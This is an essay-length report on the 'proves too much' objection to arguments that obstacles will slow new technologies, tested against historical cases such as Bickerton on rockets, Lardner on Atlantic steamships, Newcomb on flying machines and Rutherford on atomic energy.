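# The "proves too much" objection to arguments against rapid technological change

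## What the objection says and which arguments it answers

The "proves too much" objection is a reply to people who argue that a technology will fail or arrive slowly because of the obstacles it faces. The objector points to an earlier technology that arrived quickly despite equally bad obstacles, and concludes that arguments from such obstacles are unreliable. People have used this reply in disputes over rockets, atomic energy, computer chips and vaccines, and recently over advanced AI.

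The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke was fond of an example about the motor car. In an article about life in the year 2001, he wrote that critics of the first cars accepted that engineers would fix the breakdowns but still expected cars to be of little use, because there were no roads outside the cities. Clarke replied that within a lifetime much of the United States had turned into road. The critics, whom he doesn't name, were right that the roads were missing but wrongly assumed that this wouldn't change. Anyone who now argues that a new machine will remain marginal because it lacks infrastructure can expect this example in reply.

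In this report, a *barrier* is anything that someone has to remove, avoid or pay for before a technology works or spreads. A *barrier argument* concludes from the existence of barriers that the technology will fail or come slowly. The *test case* is the earlier technology that the objector cites in reply.

### Proving too much

An argument proves too much when its reasoning also leads to conclusions that are obviously false. The blogger Scott Alexander gave this definition in *Proving Too Much*, a 2013 post on Slate Star Codex. In his example, a believer tells an atheist that atheism is untenable because nobody can disprove the existence of God. The atheist answers that nobody can disprove the existence of Bigfoot either, and the believer presumably doesn't want to accept that Bigfoot exists.

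The technique is much older than the blog post. In the eleventh century, Anselm of Canterbury argued that God is the greatest being anyone can conceive, that a being which exists is greater than one which doesn't, and that God must therefore exist. Gaunilo, a Benedictine monk of the same period, used the same steps to argue that the greatest conceivable island must exist, since an island that exists is greater than one that doesn't. His objection required only that readers not believe in the island, so he did not have to say which of Anselm's steps was wrong, a question on which philosophers still disagree. Anselm rejected the comparison, replying that the reasoning works only for the greatest conceivable being.

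Textbooks confuse people by listing "proving too much" among the fallacies. One of Alexander's readers asked how it could be a fallacy when it looked like a good logical move. Alexander agreed that the name is bad, because the fallacy is in making an argument that proves too much, and pointing this out is correct reasoning. For example, if Anselm's reasoning is sound, the perfect island exists. The island doesn't exist, so the reasoning isn't sound.

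Other readers in the same Slate Star Codex discussion pointed out two limits of the technique. One pointed out that it shows that an argument is flawed but not where the flaw is. Another pointed out that it always relies on an analogy, so a bad analogy makes a bad objection. A third thought the Bigfoot example was a bad analogy, since investigators can test alleged hair samples and footprints but have no such test for a deity. When the objection is applied to technologies, most of the problems come from its reliance on analogy.

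### The objection in four steps

Applied to technology, the objection goes like this:

1. Someone argues that a new technology will not come soon, because it faces barriers of kind K.
2. A past technology faced barriers of the same kind, and they were as severe.
3. The past technology came quickly anyway.
4. So the inference from "barriers of kind K" to "not soon" is unreliable.

Most of the disagreement is about the second step, the *parity premise*. The third step can usually be settled from the historical record, although no one can judge whether something happened "quickly" without a starting date.

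In 1926 a professor named A. W. Bickerton published a calculation meant to prove that no projectile could reach the Moon. Clarke's "Hazards of Prophecy" (1962), a two-part essay that opens his book *Profiles of the Future*, reproduces it. A projectile needs a speed of 7 miles a second to escape the Earth, and at that speed each gram has 15,180 calories of energy. Nitroglycerine, which Bickerton called the most violent explosive available, holds less than 1,500 calories per gram, about a tenth of the energy needed to lift even itself out of the Earth's gravity. Bickerton concluded that sending a projectile to the Moon was "basically impossible".

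Clarke found two errors. The first is judging a fuel by how violently it explodes, when mixtures such as kerosene and liquid oxygen hold far more energy by weight than nitroglycerine. The second and worse error is assuming that the fuel has to escape along with the payload. A rocket burns its fuel close to the Earth and leaves it behind, so a fuel with a tenth of the required energy per pound can still work if the rocket carries at least ten pounds of it for each pound of payload. In practice it needs a good deal more, because tanks and motors have weight too.

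This is a different kind of rebuttal from Gaunilo's. In *One Man's Modus Ponens*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern quotes the philosopher Gary Drescher's distinction between *countering* an argument, which means arguing for the opposite conclusion, and *invalidating* it, which means finding the step that fails. Clarke invalidated Bickerton's argument. Someone using the proves-too-much objection does neither. A layman in 1926 who could not follow Bickerton's calculation might have said that the astronomer Simon Newcomb had been just as confident that aeroplanes were impossible, and had been wrong. That would have been a fair reason to distrust Bickerton, but it would not have shown the layman which line of the calculation was wrong.

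Refuting Bickerton's argument would also not have shown when, or whether, a rocket would reach the Moon. Refuting a bad argument that a technology won't arrive soon gives no reason to think that it will. The technology may face another barrier that the critic didn't mention, or nobody may want it enough to build it. As Drescher says of invalidated arguments generally, the conclusion may still be true for other reasons. Grounds for expecting a Moon rocket eventually had to come from elsewhere, such as the equations of rocket flight, which Konstantin Tsiolkovsky in Russia, Robert Goddard in the United States and Hermann Oberth in Romania had worked out.

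### "Impossible", "not by then" and "probably not by then"

How much damage a test case does depends on what the critic claimed, and critics of new technology make at least three different claims.

A claim of impossibility like Bickerton's rests on the general principle that nothing with this barrier can ever work. A single counterexample refutes a principle of that form, no matter how long the counterexample took.

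Other critics say *not by this date*, and a test case against them has to be fast as well as successful. A technology that overcame the same barrier after forty years does not answer someone who says a new one will not be ready in ten. Such claims can be vague about the date, as Vannevar Bush's was. Bush, who had directed the American scientific effort in the Second World War, told a Senate committee in December 1945 that a rocket able to carry an atomic bomb 3,000 miles to a chosen city was "impossible for many years", and that he was confident it would not come for a very long time. Clarke counts this among the great blunders, since the Soviet Union flew such a rocket in 1957 and launched Sputnik with it that year. But Bush named no date, and whether twelve years counts as "many" is hard to settle, so his forecast is less obviously false than Bickerton's. His advice to leave such a rocket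 out of one's thinking was certainly bad, because twelve years is well within the period a defence planner should worry about.

The most careful critics claim only that a technology will *probably* not arrive by a given date, and one counterexample can't refute that. Suppose a critic holds that nine out of ten technologies with a certain barrier take longer than a decade. If the cases are independent, the chance that at least one of ten such technologies arrives within a decade is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A single fast arrival is therefore consistent with the critic's view. A comment exchange on Slate Star Codex gives an everyday example. A father says that his daughter's boyfriend is a bad influence because he is a criminal, and she answers that Martin Luther King was a criminal too. One reader replied on the father's behalf that criminals are bad influences more often than other people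 are, so the boyfriend's being a criminal is still evidence, though not proof, that he is a bad influence.

A case of fast change should still lower the careful critic's confidence somewhat. How much depends on how many slow cases there are to compare it with and on how the objector chose it. Forecasters who multiply together probabilities for a list of obstacles are also making a probabilistic claim, so a famous surprise from history can't refute them either.

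Clarke addressed only the first target. He collected his examples to show that people misuse the word "impossible", and in the introduction to *Profiles of the Future* he wrote that it made no difference to his inquiry whether a thing took ten years or ten thousand: "My only concern is with what, not with when" (1999 edition, excerpted in Arsov 2025, *Quotes*). Anyone who uses his examples in an argument about dates needs to check how long each technology took.

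### What the defender can say back

The obvious reply is that the present case differs in a relevant way from the past case it is compared to. P. E. Cleator, the founder of the British Interplanetary Society, had used the proves-too-much objection, reminding readers that people once thought heavier-than-air flight impossible. The astronomer Richard van der Riet Woolley rejected the comparison when he reviewed Cleator's book *Rockets Through Space* in *Nature* in March 1936. In the passage that Clarke quotes, he wrote that such an analogy "may be misleading, and we believe it to be so in this case".

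Woolley turned out to be wrong about rockets, but he was entitled to treat them as an exception. An aeroplane gets its lift and oxygen from the air, and a Moon rocket can't rely on air for either, so success with aeroplanes didn't guarantee success with rockets. But Woolley's exception is special pleading, because the passage only calls the difficulties of spaceflight fundamental and doesn't identify a relevant difference.

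The Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell answered the objection more thoroughly in 1941. He began a paper with a newspaper's remark that flight to the Moon now seemed less remote than television had seemed a hundred years earlier, and he answered this analogy with a calculation. He concluded that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at take-off for each pound of payload it carried on the round trip. Clarke put the right figure at very roughly one ton. Campbell's mathematics was correct, but he had assumed a wasteful path and an acceleration so low that the rocket would burn most of its fuel fighting gravity. A critic can therefore answer the objection properly, by giving a specific difference that others can check, and still be wrong by a factor of about a million. But because Campbell's answer was specific, anyone who doubted it could see which assumptions to challenge.

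A critic can also narrow the argument. Woolley became Astronomer Royal in 1956 and told the press that space travel was "utter bilge". He also told *Time* magazine that he didn't think anybody would ever put up enough money. In 1995 J. A. Terry and John Rudge, who had heard him on the radio, wrote to *New Scientist* that the newspapers had quoted only part of his sentence. By their account, he had said that "all this talk about space travel" was bilge, and added that putting a man on the Moon would cost as much as a major war.

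That argument is about money, and the aeroplane doesn't answer it, because the Wright brothers paid for theirs out of their bicycle business. An objector would have needed a case in which somebody had spent that much on a machine of doubtful use. In the introduction that Arsov reproduces, Clarke conceded that his own side, the enthusiasts of the 1930s, would have given up if they had known that space vehicles would cost billions of dollars, since nobody then could believe in such sums. But the narrower claim, "too expensive for any government we can foresee", is much weaker than "essentially impracticable", and a change of government or a rivalry between two governments can overturn it.

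The last reply is to accept the conclusion that the objector thinks absurd. Gwern explains the logic with the saying that one man's modus ponens is another man's modus tollens. Modus ponens is the inference from "A" and "if A then B" to "B", and modus tollens is the inference from "if A then B" and "not B" to "not A". Two people who agree on "if A then B" can therefore reach opposite conclusions, depending on whether they find A or not-B more credible. In one of Gwern's examples, if killing dogs for food is wrong because dogs suffer and are intelligent, then killing pigs for food is wrong for the same reason. Some people will reject the argument about dogs because of this, and others will stop eating pork.

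Defenders can't make this reply in full when the test case is a technology that succeeded, since nobody can accept the conclusion that aeroplanes don't fly. But a defender can accept a weaker conclusion about forecasts, that the reasoning would have led people to bet against the test case and that this was the right bet given what anybody knew at the time. Sometimes it plainly was. A person who bets against a horse at 20 to 1 has not reasoned badly merely because the horse wins. The reply becomes suspicious when the defender has to use it repeatedly, since a method that would have led people to bet against ten successes in a row is a poor one, whatever the excuse for each.

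All three replies take longer to state than the objection does. Alexander said he liked the technique because it disposed of a complicated argument in about five seconds. One of his readers disliked it because the honest answer is often a subtle distinction between two cases, which sounds like an excuse to an audience.

In an essay that The Volokh Conspiracy excerpted under the title *The Fallacy Fallacy*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry recalls asking his critical thinking students to find fallacies in newspaper articles and political debates. He dropped the exercise after a few years. The students saw fallacies everywhere and thought labelling them was enough, but most of their examples turned out not to be fallacies on closer inspection. When he tried the exercise himself, he mostly found none. He and two colleagues argued in *Argumentation* in 2015 that every so-called fallacy closely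 resembles some legitimate form of reasoning, and that arguments lie on a continuum from weak to strong with no formal test to divide them. The reply "They said that about aeroplanes" can be misused as a label in the same way, and it has force only when the parity premise is filled in.

### Five kinds of barrier and a stock of examples

Filling in the parity premise means saying what kind of barrier each technology faced. Five kinds cover most of the arguments:

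- A *physical limit*, such as the energy shortage that Bickerton thought he had found.
- A *missing component*. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose mechanical computer, the Analytical Engine, in the nineteenth century. By Clarke's account he could not complete it because nobody could yet cut cogs and gears as precisely as he needed, and automatic computers had to wait for the electronics of the 1940s.
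- A *cost*, such as Woolley's major war.
- A *waiting time*, meaning a step that extra money does little to shorten. A medical trial that has to follow its patients for a year takes a year.
- A *rule or institution*: a law, a licence, or a body whose consent or budget the project needs. Clarke blamed the Pentagon's duty to taxpayers for its decision to drop long-range rockets for almost half a decade, while Soviet engineers looked at the same figures and built one.

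Most technologies face several of these barriers at once, and a similarity between two technologies on one barrier is weak evidence that they are similar on the others. By 1969 engineers had overcome every physical barrier to walking on the Moon. People then stopped going, which Clarke had not expected, and he wrote in his 1999 foreword that the date of a return depended on politics and economics as much as on technology.

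Many of the examples that objectors use come from Clarke's "Hazards of Prophecy", but the habit is older than the essay. *Going Up* (1957), published in The Spectator that May, a few months before Sputnik, describes a veteran of the British Interplanetary Society dismissing the Astronomer Royal by pointing out that Newcomb, a greater astronomer, had denied that aeroplanes could fly. Clarke gathered such cases and sorted them into two classes. A *failure of nerve* occurs when the critic has all the relevant facts, or could find them in a library, but will not follow them to their conclusion. Bickerton and Campbell failed in this way, because the correct results on rockets were already in print. A *failure of imagination* occurs when the critic reasons properly from the known facts but a vital fact is still undiscovered. Clarke's second chapter, "The Failure of Imagination", gives the example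 of the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that astronomers could never learn the chemical composition of the stars. The spectroscope, which can determine composition from starlight, proved him wrong, and Clarke says that nobody can blame Comte for not imagining it.

An objector can check whether a critic today is suffering from a failure of nerve by looking for a worked-out design or published result that the critic has ignored. There is no such check for a failure of imagination, because Clarke himself says that no one can anticipate breakthroughs of that kind. Comte's case therefore shows that surprises happen, but it doesn't help predict which technology will get the next one.

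Clarke was also looking for mistakes, so his essay has a serious selection effect and can't show how often sceptics are right. His own table of things that people had long expected puts flying machines and telephones in the same column as immortality, levitation and telepathy. Some of his stories are also imprecise. In the 1962 text, critics of the first locomotives warned that passengers would suffocate at thirty miles an hour, but the 1999 edition gives the figure as twenty, and neither version names a critic.

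Before using a historical case as a test case, we need to know exactly what the critic argued, which premise failed, and how long the barrier lasted from the day of the argument. Bickerton argued that a Moon shot was impossible because he assumed that the fuel must escape with the payload. That premise was false, and the energy barrier he described never existed. A Soviet probe hit the Moon thirty-three years after he made the argument. Woolley argued in 1936 that spaceflight was impracticable, and Sputnik was launched twenty-one years later. By 1956 his argument was about who would pay, and within five years the United States government took on the Apollo programme.

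## Steamships and aeroplanes: arguments from scaling laws

Doubling the length, breadth and depth of an object makes its surface four times as large and its volume eight times as large. This *square-cube relation* is central to two famous failed predictions about technology. In 1836 the science lecturer Dionysius Lardner argued that steamships could not carry enough coal to run regularly from Britain to New York without stopping. He went wrong because he left the relation out of his calculation. In 1901 and 1903 the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that nobody could build a useful flying machine from known materials. He stated the relation correctly but treated it as close to a proof that men would not fly, when it shows only that a larger machine needs more speed and a more powerful engine for its weight.

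### Lardner and the Atlantic

At a meeting of the Great Western Railway's directors in October 1835, someone remarked on the length of the planned line from London to Bristol. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel suggested making it longer, with a steamboat from Bristol to New York. Most of those present took this as a joke, but a few took it seriously, and early in 1836 they formed a company to build the ship.

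Lardner lectured on the subject in Bristol on 25 August 1836, at a crowded meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. The Association's proceedings gave no report of what he said, so his figures come from The Times of 27 August. He imagined a ship of 1,600 tons with engines of 400 horsepower. She would need 1,348 tons of coal, and a further 400 tons, presumably for machinery, would bring her load to 1,748 tons, more than her whole tonnage. He concluded that a steamer could run at most 2,080 miles before taking on more coal. (The newspaper also gave the coal as 2⅓ tons for each horsepower, which comes to only 933 tons. Since the other figures add up, this one is probably a misprint.)

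Lardner thought that a bigger ship, with more room for coal, would get no further than a small one. An *Edinburgh Review* article of April 1837 that sets out his views argues that as a ship's capacity grows, the power of its engines must grow "in the same ratio or nearly so", and its coal consumption must grow with the engines. A ship of twice the capacity would therefore carry twice the coal but burn it twice as fast. Reaching New York would require getting half as much work again from each ton of coal, which the best engine builders of the day could not do.

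A ship's engines have to overcome the resistance of the water, which depends mainly on the surface of the hull, so their power does not have to grow in proportion to the ship's capacity. If it did, Lardner would have been right. Brunel had pointed out in January 1836, in a passage he added to the promoters' published report, that tonnage increases as the cube of a ship's dimensions and resistance only about as the square.

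Let L be the length of a ship whose proportions stay fixed. The coal it can carry grows as L³, while the coal it burns per mile at a given speed grows with resistance, as L². Its range is the first quantity divided by the second, so it grows as L. Lardner thought the voyage to New York was 1.5 times as long as a steamer's range. A ship 1.5 times as large in every dimension would carry about 3.4 times the coal and burn about 2.25 times as much per mile, so it would go about 1.5 times as far, enough to reach New York with no improvement in the engines.

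Lardner could have known that a hull's drag grows with its surface area. *Steamships, Part I* (2023) recounts that the scholar Mark Beaufoy had shown this by testing hulls in water, and that his son published the results in 1834. Brunel also pointed out several errors after the Bristol lecture, though most of the audience still sided with Lardner. In Clarke's terms this was a failure of nerve, since the fact that refuted Lardner's argument was already in print.

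### The two crossings of April 1838

Brunel's steamship Great Western left Bristol on 8 April 1838 and reached New York on the afternoon of 23 April. She had burned three quarters of her coal and had nearly 200 tons left, so she started with about 800 tons and used about 600.

A rival company had chartered the Sirius, a coastal packet of 700 tons, to get there first. She arrived a few hours ahead, after a crossing from Cork that Invention & Technology's *The Annihilation Of Time And Space* puts at nineteen days. According to a popular story, her crew had burned all the coal and everything else on board that would catch fire, including a child's doll, though the doll may be an embellishment. The smaller ship barely made it over a shorter route while the larger one had fuel to spare, as Brunel's rule predicts. By leaving from Cork, the Sirius also came close to following Lardner's advice to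 shorten the trip by starting from the west coast of Ireland.

Size doesn't fully explain Lardner's error. The Great Western made the voyage at 1,340 tons, so if Lardner was using the ordinary measure of tonnage, she was smaller than the ship he had said could not make it. She also burned less than half the coal he had allowed. Good weather may explain some of the difference, since Lardner had to allow for bad passages as well as quick ones. But Thomas Guppy, one of the ship's promoters, had told a meeting in 1837 that Lardner's fuel data were unreliable, and the voyage suggests that he was right. Lardner's argument therefore had a false premise about scaling and a poor estimate of consumption, either of which might have been enough to make it fail.

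### What Lardner claimed

People told the story against Lardner for the rest of his life. The Spectator remarked in December 1853 that people periodically brought up his mistake and that his defence had changed. He had once said he meant only that such voyages could not make money, but more recently, in a letter to The Times, he had denied ever holding the opinion.

Lardner had some grounds for complaint. The *Edinburgh Review* article's summary of the 1836 lecture reports that he called a "permanent and profitable" non-stop service highly improbable "in the present state of the steam-engine". The same article says explicitly that a steamer might make the run on some occasion. He also expected engines to improve, and in *The Steam Engine Explained and Illustrated* (1836) he discussed ways of saving fuel, such as wrapping boilers in felt. The most quoted remark, that one might as well talk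 of a voyage to the Moon, is usually traced to a speech in Liverpool in December 1835. It is weaker evidence of what he thought than his published arguments, which don't depend on it.

Lardner's defenders claimed too much. Scientific American's *Scientific Papers* (1853) said that he had always thought ocean steam navigation was practicable and had doubted only that it could succeed commercially without a government subsidy. The magazine relied on a speech that it dated to Bristol in 1837. The British Association met in Liverpool that year, and the *Athenæum* reported that Lardner "did not now deny" at that meeting that the voyage might be practicable, which suggests that he had denied it before. In any case, a limit of about 2,000 miles between coaling stops is a claim about coal and distance. The *Edinburgh Review* article also said that a steamer could not cross without refuelling in the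 conditions that gave sailing ships their average outward passage of thirty-six days. That is a physical claim about ordinary weather. One quick April crossing does not refute it, but the regular service that the Great Western then ran between Bristol and New York until the end of 1846 counts against it.

The claim about money was much better. The Great Western carried seven passengers on its first trip out and sixty-eight on the way home. A fire on board had reportedly frightened off about fifty more before the first trip. Cunard's line, which made Atlantic steam routine in the 1840s, had a British government mail contract. Scientific American called Lardner a true prophet because the American government had been increasing its subsidy to the rival Collins line.

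### An early use of the objection, and a bad one

The Scientific American article was itself a reply to a proves-too-much objection. The inventor John Ericsson had built a ship driven by hot air instead of steam, and the magazine had said that it could never compete. The Louisville Journal replied that scientists had been wrong before, since Lardner had claimed to prove that steamers could not cross the Atlantic and a group in Bristol had then succeeded in doing it.

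The magazine replied by comparing speeds. The steamship Baltic had taken 33 hours of sailing time from New York to Alexandria, Virginia, while the hot-air ship had taken 73 even by its supporters' count. The magazine was right about the ship, and within a few years the owners had replaced its hot-air engines with steam engines.

In the same year Thomas Hart Benton, a politician, told much the same story in a letter supporting a railway to the Pacific. Scientific American's *Scientific Men Misrepresented* (1853) quotes him on the scientific man whose book against Atlantic steamships came off the press just as a steamer arrived. So in 1853 people used one test case to support both the hot-air engine, which failed, and the Pacific railway, which was finished in 1869. Lardner's mistake was about how a ship's resistance grows with its size. It had no bearing on hot-air engines or on laying track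 across mountains, so neither the newspaper nor Benton had established parity.

### Newcomb and the flying machine

In a chapter of *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), Newcomb explained that doubling a steamship's dimensions multiplies its carrying capacity by eight but its resistance by only four, and he credited this square-cube law with the growth of ocean liners. His argument against flying machines was that the same law works in reverse for them.

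Simon Newcomb set out a scaling argument against flying machines in McClure's Magazine in September 1901 and again in The Independent on 22 October 1903. If one machine is twice the size of another of identical design in every dimension, it weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area, so each square foot of wing has to hold up twice the weight. Newcomb inferred that the smallest possible machine would be the first to succeed. A watchmaker might build one that could carry a button around a room, but each enlargement would bring it closer to the size at which it could no longer lift itself. He found the same pattern in nature, where most flying animals are insects and the largest is the condor, which reportedly struggles to take off after a large meal.

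The geometry is correct, but the lift of a wing depends on speed as well as area. In modern notation,

lift = ½ρv²SC,

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the wing area and C a number that depends on the shape and angle of the wing. In level flight the lift equals the weight. If the weight on each square foot doubles, the machine can stay up by flying √2 times as fast, or about 41% faster. The power needed to keep it moving is the drag multiplied by the speed, and for machines of the same shape drag is a fixed fraction of weight. The larger machine therefore also needs about 41% more power for each pound it weighs.

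| When every dimension doubles | Steamship | Aeroplane of the same design |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 8 times | 8 times |
| Hull surface or wing area | 4 times | 4 times |
| Effect | Range at a given speed doubles | Speed and power per pound must both rise by about 41% |

Newcomb reasoned that an engine of twice the size would have less than eight times the power, so power per pound falls as the machine grows, while the power per pound needed to fly rises. Any given design and type of engine therefore has a largest size that can fly. Whether a machine carrying a man is above or below that size depends on how light the engine and frame are, which can't be worked out from geometry. Newcomb never calculated it, and neither article estimates how much power a man-carrying machine would need or compares such a figure with the engines on sale.

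He did see the importance of speed. Earlier in the chapter he explained that a flat surface at almost any tilt will support any required weight if it moves fast enough. His objection was practical. He thought a pilot flying at several hundred feet per second would plummet if he slowed down, and that no inventor had devised a convincing way to land, even on paper.

The inventor Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that a designer could also get around the law by changing the design as the machine grew, making it equivalent to many small machines joined together. Newcomb granted that this was "quite true" and said that his law applied only to machines built on the same model throughout. That is a large concession, because anyone trying to build a man-carrying aeroplane could change the design as they scaled up from a toy. Stacking two wings, for instance, doubles the area without making either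 wing longer. Newcomb's only remaining reply was to ask how anyone would combine the forces of so many small machines.

### What a careful reader could have known by 1903

Newcomb's argument had more force as a claim about materials and engines. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), he wrote that a machine able to carry one man required "some new metal or some new force". The metal he described would form a sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick, as stiff as a board and weighing no more than a ton. In aluminium, which was already on the market, such a sheet would weigh about 1.1 metric tons. It would not be stiff, but a builder can get stiffness from the structure, as bridge engineers do, by bracing light struts with wire. The engineer Octave Chanute had used this kind of trussing on a biplane glider in 1896.

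Chanute's gliders were also relevant to the problem of landing. In *Chanute Experiments*, Chanute insisted on full-sized machines with an operator aboard, and noted that the operator needed to make only small movements except when landing. Otto Lilienthal had made many hundreds of glides in Germany before a crash killed him in 1896. Gliding was dangerous, but men had landed safely many times by keeping up their forward speed until they were close to the ground.

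Newcomb's claim that the first successful flyer would carry nothing heavier than an insect was out of date when he made it. In May 1896 Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, had flown an unmanned steam-powered model of about 25 pounds for more than half a mile over the Potomac. Both men worked in Washington, and Newcomb opened his later article with the failure of Langley's full-sized machine.

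When Newcomb discussed engines, he wrote about steam and electricity but did not mention petrol. The Brazilian aeronaut Alberto Santos-Dumont had already put a petrol motor on a balloon. Chanute's survey of March 1904, reproduced by the history of science website Todayinsci, describes how Santos-Dumont won a prize in 1901 by flying three and a half miles and back in half an hour. Newcomb believed that people almost never solve a problem that defeated their predecessors unless they discover some agency their predecessors had no conception of. By that rule, flight had good prospects in 1903, because the petrol engine was an agency that earlier inventors had lacked.

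### The Wright brothers

Wilbur and Orville Wright did the calculation that Newcomb had left out. They worked out from their own measurements that they needed an engine of about eight horsepower weighing no more than about 200 pounds. No manufacturer would supply one, so they built it with their mechanic, Charles Taylor. It gave about twelve horsepower and weighed roughly 180 pounds, and the extra power allowed them to strengthen the aeroplane.

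The Wrights' engine was not especially good. Langley's assistant Charles Manly had built a better one, which produced about fifty horsepower and weighed around 200 pounds, but Langley's full-sized machine still fell into the Potomac twice, in October and December 1903. The Wrights were ahead because of their work on wings and control. They started with a kite in 1899 and then built gliders, which they steered by twisting the wings so that one side lifted more than the other. When their 1901 glider disappointed them, they built a small wind tunnel and tested some two hundred wing shapes. In 1902 they added a movable rudder and made hundreds of glides, so they were practised pilots before they had an engine. Newcomb had come close to the problem of control when he wrote that a bird has its own brain and nerves but a machine needs a man's, though he was thinking mainly of the man's weight.

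On 17 December 1903, eight weeks after the Independent article, the Wright brothers made four flights near Kitty Hawk. Orville flew 120 feet in 12 seconds on the first, and Wilbur flew 852 feet in 59 seconds on the last. Their machine was made of wood, cloth and wire, had about 510 square feet of wing, and moved through the air at about 30 miles an hour, or 44 feet per second. Newcomb's figure of a few hundred feet per second was for a wing of 100 square feet. The Wrights could fly more slowly because they had five times that wing area.

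### Whether Newcomb said that flight was impossible

Newcomb's writing on aeroplanes was more qualified than the arguments that cite him suggest. Those arguments, including ones about rockets in the 1950s, portray him as denying that aeroplanes could fly. In 1901 he declined to answer the question yes or no. In 1903, according to the text on Todayinsci, he wrote that "quite likely the twentieth century is destined to see" natural forces that would carry people between continents faster than a bird. In the 1906 reprint he says only that this is "not impossible". He may have grown more cautious, or he may have been combining texts, since he explained in the book's preface that the chapter came mainly from The Independent and partly from McClure's.

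Newcomb's strong claim was that no combination of known substances, known machinery and known forces could make a practicable machine in which men would fly long distances, and he thought the demonstration as complete as any in physics. The Wrights' 852-foot flight did not quite refute this. Their 24-mile flight in October 1905 very nearly did, and by 1911 the question was settled. In August of that year Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York in stages, in an aeroplane that used nothing unknown to an engineer in 1903. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* printed Newcomb's sentence about long distances beside the news.

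Newcomb's error is therefore a fair test case against anyone who cites a general law to claim that something cannot be done with known means, when nobody has worked out the numbers. But it is a poor one against the claim that a technology needs a discovery first, since such claims are sometimes true and Newcomb was wrong only in thinking that flight needed one.

Newcomb also expected the objection. In 1901 he predicted that if he argued against flight, people would remind him of philosophers who had declared things impossible that later came to pass. He replied that "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible" was a bad inference when applied to a wonder that people had long sought and never found. He compared flight to squaring the circle, which mathematicians attempted for thousands of years before proving that it could not be done. The comparison has some merit, because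 long failure is evidence of difficulty. But Newcomb had no proof that flight was impossible, only a law that he admitted did not apply to machines of a different design. Centuries of failure by people without a light engine were also weak evidence about whether someone with one would succeed.

Newcomb's doubts about the usefulness of flying machines held up for longer. He wrote in 1901 that even with a new metal or force, a flying machine could not be expected to do more than carry its owner. In 1908, when the newspapers were full of flying, he still argued in a British review that its prospects were limited, as The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* (1908) reported from New Zealand. The first scheduled aeroplane service for passengers began in Florida in January 1914, carried one passenger at a time across Tampa Bay, and lasted a few months. In his 1903 article, Newcomb had recommended giant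 airships over aeroplanes, and Zeppelins carried paying passengers in Germany from 1910.

Aeroplanes became militarily important in the First World War, little more than a decade after Kitty Hawk. John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew nonstop across the Atlantic in 1919, and regular aeroplane passenger service followed in 1939. Newcomb had also doubted that aircraft could compete with steamships on that route, and ships carried more passengers than aircraft did until the late 1950s. Supersonic airliners later showed that speed alone did not guarantee a profit.

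## Atomic energy, 1933 to 1945

The two best-known sceptics of atomic energy had better reasons than Lardner and Newcomb, who overlooked things that a careful reader could have pointed out at the time. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms because every known way of splitting them used far more energy than it released. This was a real barrier until a discovery that almost nobody expected removed it. In 1939 Niels Bohr thought that an atomic bomb would take the entire effort of a country. This barrier was also real, but the United States government paid to overcome it.

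### Rutherford and "moonshine"

Scientists had known since the early 1900s that radioactive atoms hold about a million times as much energy as the same weight of fuel, but they had no way to release it on demand. In 1932 John Cockcroft and E. T. S. Walton, working in Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge, fired protons at lithium and split some of its nuclei in two. Newspapers ran excited stories about boundless energy, which irritated Rutherford. In September 1933 he told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that such talk was "moonshine".

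His argument was about the balance of energy. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, a history of how scientists reacted to the discovery, give the figures he used in a lecture in 1936. Each lithium nucleus that split released about 17 million electron-volts, but only one proton in a hundred million scored a hit. If each proton carried one million electron-volts, then

energy in ÷ energy out = (100 million × 1 million) ÷ 17 million ≈ 6 million.

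Rutherford also held that nuclei are too far apart for the break-up of one to disturb the next, so experimenters had to supply the energy for each reaction separately.

Rutherford, as Badash and colleagues quote him, limited his claim to what people could do "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". The claim was true with that limit, but the limit is missing from the sentence in The Times that the physicist B. Cameron Reed reproduces in his collection of quotations on the bomb, and from the cable that New Zealanders read in the Evening Star's *Marsh of Science* (1933). Rutherford was also less certain than the word "moonshine" suggests. Around 1930 he had told the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence, and in the 1936 lecture he said that neutrons opened up new possibilities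 if someone could find a way to produce them with little energy.

Several American scientists told the Associated Press that they agreed with him. Ernest Lawrence, who built particle accelerators at Berkeley, was more hopeful and called making atomic energy usable "purely a matter of marksmanship". He was right to keep an open mind, but better marksmanship did not make it usable.

### Szilard and the discovery of fission

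Rutherford's remark bothered Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany for London when Hitler came to power, and while walking in London that autumn he thought of a way around it. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those could set off two more nuclei, and after ten rounds there would be about a thousand neutrons. In such a *chain reaction*, the experimenter has to supply only the first neutron.

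Szilard didn't know of any element that behaved like this, but he applied for a patent in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. His candidate was beryllium, which doesn't work. He had also taken Rutherford a different scheme that used protons, and told a friend that he was "thrown out of Rutherford's office". In the last days of 1938, after another candidate, indium, had failed, he asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent.

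That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, an element about half as heavy. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out over Christmas that the uranium nucleus had split in two and released about 200 million electron-volts. Szilard heard the news in January and cabled London to disregard his letter. By April, teams in Paris and New York had shown that each split releases two or three neutrons. Rutherford's energy balance no longer applied, because these neutrons could split more uranium nuclei.

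In Clarke's terms this was mostly a failure of imagination, since the vital fact was undiscovered in 1933. Some of the relevant ideas and data were available before fission was discovered. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested in 1934 that a heavy nucleus hit by neutrons might break into several large fragments, and the known masses of the elements implied that this would release energy. When Frisch told Bohr about fission, Bohr struck his forehead and exclaimed "Oh, what fools we have been!" But for four decades physicists had seen atoms give off only small particles, so they had reason to expect nothing larger.

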